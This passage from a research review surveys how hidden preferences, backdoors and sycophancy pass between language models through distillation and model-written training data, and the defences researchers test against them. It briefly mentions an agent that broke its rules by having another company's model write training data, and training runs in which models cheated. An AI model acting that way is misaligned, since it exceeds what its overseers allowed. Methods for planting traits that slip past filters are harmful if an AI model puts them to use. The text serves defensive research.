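When the judge came from the other model family, its scores still reflected its favourite animal in nearly every combination, but the researchers detected no transfer to the student in any of them. They also detected none in 16 tests with larger judges, even when the judge came from the student's own family. Many judges built on the student's own model also failed to pass on their preference, and sometimes wording the same preference differently removed the effect. As with the number sequences in the owl experiments, transfer depends on how closely the two models match. A parent that grades copies of itself would often be a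 close match.

The effects were very small. A typical transfer changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the paired students. When students wrote their answers freely, their choices shifted in only two combinations, possibly by chance. The judge scored how probable the text was rather than how well it met written criteria, which is closer to the on-policy distillation in Askin's experiments than to ordinary grading. However, the preference still passed in two combinations when Kim and Choi gave the student only the ranking of its eight lists, so the transfer didn't require exact scores.

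Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges disposed to be rude, harsh or persuasive. At the end of training, they detected transfer in six of twelve combinations, four towards the judge's disposition and two away from it. The choice rates implied by the students' probabilities moved by at most about one percentage point. Even so, a judge may slightly shift a preference that the student never expresses in training, which rewarding visible choices of Acme could not do.

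### Children that train the next model

A parent can also teach its child how to train models. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, recorded leading models working on training tasks from a collection of 281. They removed runs in which a model cheated, showed known bad habits or failed to improve its target model, then fine-tuned two Qwen models on the rest. The larger one's score as a trainer on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GLM-5.2's 29.5 in the same setting.

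This is close to a three-generation lineage, in which a leading model teaches a Qwen model, which then trains a smaller base model. An automatic pipeline gathered and screened the training tasks, but people designed it and chose the starting weights at each step. The researchers also filtered the records only for faults they knew about. If the leading model tended to choose slanted data that still raised test scores, its records would pass the filter, and the Qwen model could learn to do the same.

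Zheng and colleagues let GLM-5.3 help decide what it would learn. They collected 350 complete records of agents training models, had GLM-5.3 judge the quality of each decision, and trained it to imitate only the decisions that passed. Its score at training models rose from 36.6 to 48.2, compared with 45.6 when it learned from the full records. GLM-5.3 didn't set the benchmark questions, so these scores give some independent evidence that the selection improved its skill.

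GLM-5.3 judged each decision three times, and Zheng and colleagues took the majority view. A majority vote can't correct a consistent bias and may strengthen it. If the model wrongly approves a certain kind of decision 90% of the time, and its three judgements are independent, the majority approves it 97% of the time. The researchers also had people check how reliable the judgements were, a step that a fully automated system might omit.

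These training studies report the finished models' scores on tests of skill. Neither PostTrainBench nor AutoTrainess has the small models train other models, and none of the studies measures whether the models share the biases of the agents that trained them. Measuring this would require two agents, identical except that one has a planted preference for Acme, each training a copy of the same base model. The researchers could then test both children for the preference and have each child train a model of its own.

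## What detects or stops the inheritance of faults?

A developer can choose or combine parent models carefully before training, check the training data, examine the finished child model, or act when a fault turns up in a family of models already in use. At the first three stages, the remedy usually has to work without anyone knowing what the fault is.

### Choosing and mixing parents

The easiest precaution is to take training text from a parent model whose base model differs from the child's. Signals hidden in numbers or code then mostly fail to transfer, but traits that show in ordinary answers can still pass to the child, as they did from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash.

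Using an unrelated parent also does not protect against someone who selects existing text to pass on a particular fault. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested a selection method devised by Aden-Ali and colleagues. They used a small OLMo model to compare the two answers in each of 740,000 preference pairs, with and without an instruction to be extremely sycophantic. They kept the 25,000 pairs in which the instruction most strengthened the model's preference for the answer already marked as better. They then trained five models on these pairs, four of which they describe as unrelated to the small OLMo. All five became more sycophantic than models trained on randomly chosen pairs.

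Combining the outputs of several teacher models may weaken hidden signals. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, used the same kind of digit-reading network and random-noise training as Kitkana and Arora. A student trained on one teacher with the same starting weights recognised 64.3% of digits. When they averaged that teacher's outputs with those of a second teacher with different starting weights, accuracy fell to 34.8%. With five teachers it was 19.8%, while guessing would give 10%. The averaged outputs contained about as much information about the digits as a single teacher's, so the student apparently could no longer use it.

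This setting is tiny, with a network of about 670,000 weights, and the hidden "trait" is a skill rather than a fault. Chauhan and Shah say they have not tested the remedy in realistic distillation or checked whether it preserves the abilities a developer wants to pass on. The extra teachers also had their own random starting weights. Specialists fine-tuned from one base model, like the ones DeepSeek merges, start from the same weights, so combining them may give much less protection.

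It is also unclear how much a teacher must differ from its student to stop the transfer. Chauhan and Shah gradually moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's and measured how similarly the two networks represented the same images, on a scale where 1 means identical. The student's accuracy followed this measure closely (a correlation of 0.98), and the student had lost about half its advantage when similarity fell to 0.85. When they instead made the teacher drift by training it in larger steps, the transfer had already disappeared at 0.89. A developer therefore can't rely on one safe level of similarity, even in this small network.

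### Keeping only what the parents agree on

Averaging dilutes a fault that only one parent has, but requiring the parents to agree can remove most of it. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) start with several datasets meant to teach the same skill and fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. These models act as teachers, jointly writing new answers to all the prompts one token at a time, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on those answers.

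In the simplest version, each token's score is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it:

score(token) = min pᵢ(token)

Each option's score is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, and the scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. For example, suppose two teachers are trained on different datasets, one of which contains advertising for Acme. The teacher trained on that dataset ends 70% of its answers with an advertisement, and the other does so in 1%. Averaging their probabilities gives 35.5%. Taking the lowest gives 1% for an advertisement and 30% for none, so the rescaled probability of an advertisement is 0.01/0.31, or about 3%. A second version starts from the base model's probabilities and changes one only if every teacher has moved it in the same direction. It then applies the smallest of their changes. If the base model advertises 1% of the time, the result stays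 at 1%, because the second teacher didn't change that probability.

Narang and colleagues tested the second version on hidden preferences. Two datasets each taught Qwen3-8B to end its answers with a joke. Number sequences in one dataset carried a preference for pandas, and those in the other carried a preference for eagles. The final student added a joke to 86% of its answers, but its combined preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's.

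In another test, four teachers learned to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The students classified requests as accurately as the teachers and gave bad advice in no more than 5% of 80 answers, even when three of the four teachers had learned to give it.

Requiring every teacher to agree can also remove useful skills. When one of four datasets contained no jokes, the jointly written answers had none either. When only three teachers had to agree, 104 of 128 answers contained jokes. But in the medical test, the three-teacher rule produced 1, 13 and 36 bad answers out of 80 with one, two and three bad teachers respectively. Two bad teachers therefore had a noticeable effect even though the rule required three to agree.

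The method needs an extra round of fine-tuning for each dataset, and every teacher has to run for every token of the new training text. The finished student takes no more compute to run than any other model. A more serious problem is that the teachers can agree on a wrong answer. If the same parent wrote all the datasets, its preference for Acme would appear in each of them, and the student would still inherit it. Narang and colleagues also note that one dishonest supplier could pose as several, and that their experiments don't show that independently collected datasets differ enough for the method to work.

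Consensus can't remove a fault that the base model already has, because the teachers and the student all start from that model. Restarting each generation from the base limited the growth of traits in Roe's lineages, but it can't remove such a fault either. Adding human-written data can also slow or reverse that growth, but people have to write and check it in every generation, and it introduces human biases.

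### Finding a trait in the training data

Filters that check examples one at a time failed against both Gemini's traits and the owl numbers. Some newer methods look for a pattern across the whole dataset instead.

Hu and colleagues try to recover the instruction that gave a teacher its trait. Suppose a model wrote a dataset while following an instruction to love cats. Among all possible instructions, that one should make the dataset easiest for the same model to predict. For any candidate instruction s, the average prediction error is

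error(s) = constant + KL(model with the true instruction ‖ model with s)

The model predicts the dataset with the least error when it is given the true instruction. There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so the researchers' method, SALVE, begins with 128 lists of numbers that stand in for the tokens of an instruction, and adjusts them until the model predicts the dataset well. It then prompts the model to write out its instructions in words. The model often gets this wrong, so SALVE builds the text a sentence at a time, trying many continuations and keeping those that help the model predict the data best.

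In 20 runs, five for each of four animals, SALVE produced an instruction naming the right animal 18 times. An earlier method, LARGO, did so in 7 runs, and seven other methods never did. SALVE also worked on data that failed to give Llama students the preference under standard training. Llama students did pick up the preference from that data when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to their system prompt or trained only their input layer, so such a warning is not a false alarm. When Hu and colleagues diluted the biased data with unbiased numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same dilution at which students began to prefer it.

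SALVE was less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of an instruction. This matters because an ordinary inherited fault has no hidden instruction behind it. In about a third of the steering-vector runs, SALVE evaluated a text that named the animal but selected a different text, sometimes because a more generic instruction predicted the data better.

The researchers checked for false alarms by running SALVE on randomly chosen preference pairs as well as on pairs selected to make models sycophantic or harmful. For the random pairs, it almost always returned generic instructions. For the selected pairs, the results ranged from an explicit description of a malevolent AI to harmless requests for a friendly tone. One recovered instruction about sycophancy also mentioned carbohydrates. An auditing model made five guesses from each text, and a judge that knew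 the target trait checked whether any of them was right. A developer who doesn't know the fault would have to work out which of the five guesses to believe.

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for what a teacher puts into all of its data. The teacher writes datasets for several unrelated tasks. The researchers then fine-tune a copy of the base model on each dataset and compare the changes in weights. Skills should change the weights by different amounts in different tasks, while a hidden trait should change them by about the same amount every time.

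Suppose training on three datasets moves the weights by 2, 5 and 8 units in a direction related to skill, and by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in a direction related to Acme. The average change is five times larger for skill. But dividing each average by its variance gives 5/6, or 0.83, for skill and 1/0.0067, or 150, for Acme. The general formula does this for all directions together:

estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ · average change

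where S is a table of how the changes vary and covary across the datasets.

Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, using ten tasks that included summarising news and continuing lists of names. They estimated the direction from nine adapters and tried it on the tenth. Removing the right amount of change in that direction eliminated the preference without harming performance on the task. Pushing the weights much further along the direction made the model mention the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A developer could therefore learn what the trait was without having to guess it first.

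However, the calculation always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no harmful trait. A habit of writing short answers could be as consistent as a preference for Acme, so someone still has to amplify the direction and decide whether the trait is a problem. The method also requires about ten rounds of fine-tuning and can miss a fault that affects only some datasets, such as a backdoor that operates only on orders above €100,000.

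### Examining the finished child

A child can have a preference that rarely shows in its answers but slightly changes its probabilities on almost every question. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, try to make such a preference visible. They give the base model a cartridge, a short block of learned internal values that the model treats much like text it has already read. They then train only the cartridge to make the base model imitate the suspect child's probabilities on 5,000 ordinary instructions.

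The cartridge is too small to copy every difference between the child and its base. The researchers theorise that it learns the strongest and most consistent differences first and leaves out many small changes that would otherwise hide the preference. The resulting model shows the preference more openly, including on unrelated subjects. An automated auditing agent can then question this model without being told what to look for.

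Talaei and colleagues planted a preference for owls in Llama 3.2 3B and, separately, a preference for the soft drink Fanta. They ran 30 sessions with each of two auditing agents, Petri and AuditBench Investigator. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the agent identified the preference.

| Model examined | Owls, Petri | Owls, AuditBench | Fanta, Petri | Fanta, AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
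| The suspect child | 37 | 13 | 33 | 17 |
| Base with a cartridge | 70 | 30 | 100 | 67 |
| Base with a LoRA adapter | 10 | 6 | 47 | 20 |
| Fully retrained base | 17 | 11 | 47 | 40 |

The cartridge helped in every comparison, but the results varied with the preference and the auditor. The researchers had given Petri guidelines for finding preferences. They had planted the preferences by training the model to behave as if it had received an instruction. A cartridge is well suited to imitating an instruction, and they think this explains much of its advantage over LoRA. The cartridge may therefore be less effective on faults that a child picks up from ordinary training examples, although they report similar results with a Qwen model and after further training of the child.

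False alarms could be a problem when screening a large family of models. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 child models, ten of which have a hidden preference, with a method that catches 70% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The method would find seven faulty models and raise about 50 false alarms. Talaei and colleagues warn against flagging a model because of a single positive session, since the developer doesn't know which preference is real.

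Other methods compare activations instead of probabilities. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tune a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on a small amount of harmless text. They then give both models other prompts and measure how much the activations differ. Because the harmless text doesn't contain the trigger for a backdoor, the public model shouldn't learn the hidden response, and the difference should be large when the trigger appears. Haselhorst and colleagues report that the method reliably finds hidden behaviour, both in models they made and in models from other developers. They also report that prompts close in meaning to the trigger stand out. A firm might therefore notice something odd about large orders without knowing that the threshold was €100,000.

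However, comparing a child with its base is better at finding what training added than what the child started with. If the child inherited its preference for Acme from the base model's weights, both models have it, so the comparison doesn't reveal it. To find a fault in the base itself, a developer needs a reference model without that fault. Finding one is the same problem as finding a clean control for inherited weights.

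### Inferring a model's ancestry

Even these comparisons require the developer to know which base model the child came from. A developer who finds a backdoor in a purchasing assistant also needs to know whether the backdoor came from a parent model and which other models may have it.

A model's outputs can show that it is related to another. Nikolic and colleagues (2025) devised a test that compares two models' predictions of the next token. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, applied it to 160 true pairs of a base model and its descendant, and to 2,400 unrelated pairs. The test found 146 of the true pairs (a recall of 91.25%) and wrongly flagged one unrelated pair (a precision of 99.32%). But it can't show which of two related models came first.

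Li and colleagues use the models' weights to work out which model is the parent, with the help of a third model from the same family. Each model can be pictured as a point on a map, with the parent at (0, 0) and two children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Seen from the parent, the children lie in directions at right angles, which have a cosine of 0. Seen from the first child, the parent and the other child lie in fairly similar directions, with a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The parent is therefore the model from which the other two lie in less similar directions.

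The researchers tested their method on 176 language models in 16 families. It correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child pairs. A variant that compares only the main directions of change found the original base model in all 16 families. Distinguishing a parent-child pair from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The researchers took the correct answers from descriptions on Hugging Face, so any mistakes in those descriptions affect these scores.

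The method depends on sibling models having changed in different ways. If two children have moved equally far from their parent, the rule fails once the cosine between their changes exceeds 0.5. Such similarity was unusual in the families Li and colleagues studied, where many different developers had made the children. It might be much more common in a system that trained all its children with the same recipe and similar data.

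The method of Ogawa and colleagues needs only the probabilities that models assign to chosen texts, so it does not require access to their weights, which many commercial developers keep private. Without the original training examples, however, its accuracy at finding a model's parent falls from 74% to 56%. It also assumes that the investigator has every model in the family tree and knows which tasks their makers used for training. If a single generation is missing, the method could identify the wrong parent.

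Records kept during development would be more informative than any of these methods. If a Qwen model learned to favour Acme from conversations written by a Llama model, comparing weights would identify the Qwen family but not the Llama teacher. A complete record would name the exact version of the base model, every model that wrote or graded training examples, and the datasets used. It might also have exposed the agent in Rank's study that broke the rules by having an OpenAI model write training data.

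Hugging Face lets developers state which base model they used, but Ogawa and colleagues point out that this is optional and unverified. Errors in these statements can arise without dishonesty, for instance when someone re-uploads another person's model without stating its origin. An automated system could record each step as it happened, although a record written by a faulty parent model would need checking.

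### Does repairing the parent repair its children?

Repairing a parent doesn't change its existing fine-tuned children, because they have their own copies of the old weights. A child still in training also keeps the fault, because switching to a repaired parent doesn't undo what the child has already taken from the old one's weights or text. This happened with GPT-5.5, which began training before OpenAI's repair for the goblins. Good new examples may gradually correct the fault, but only if they cover the situations in which it appears. The developer has to restart the child from repaired weights and data, or correct it directly. Egan's method is one possible correction that removes the estimated trait from the child's own weights, but its tests cover only planted animal preferences.

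Specialised models made after the parent model is repaired are more likely to avoid its faults. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved the benefit of debiasing in the 2020 study mentioned earlier, but distillation passes on such repairs less well. Cheng and colleagues trained teacher models using standard training and eight debiasing methods meant to reduce reliance on the misleading cues described earlier, then distilled them into smaller students. They used two older language models, BERT and T5, and several image classifiers.

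On the language tasks, students generally scored up to 5 points lower than their teachers on examples where those cues fail, and agreed with their teachers less often than on ordinary examples. Debiasing passed on best when the teacher and student were similar in size, and the results varied with the debiasing method. The researchers suggest that a teacher may keep some bias after debiasing, which the student can then amplify. Another possible reason is that distilled students became more confident in their predictions than the same models trained without a teacher, which is particularly harmful when a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. Retesting the debiased teacher wouldn't reveal this loss, and neither would testing the student only on ordinary examples.

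Cheng and colleagues propose three ways to pass on more of the repair: adding better training examples, distilling repeatedly, and starting the student from the teacher's weights. The last conflicts with the advice to choose an unrelated teacher. Shared weights may help the student inherit the repair, but they also let it inherit faults the repair missed and make it easier for the student to pick up hidden signals in the teacher's text.
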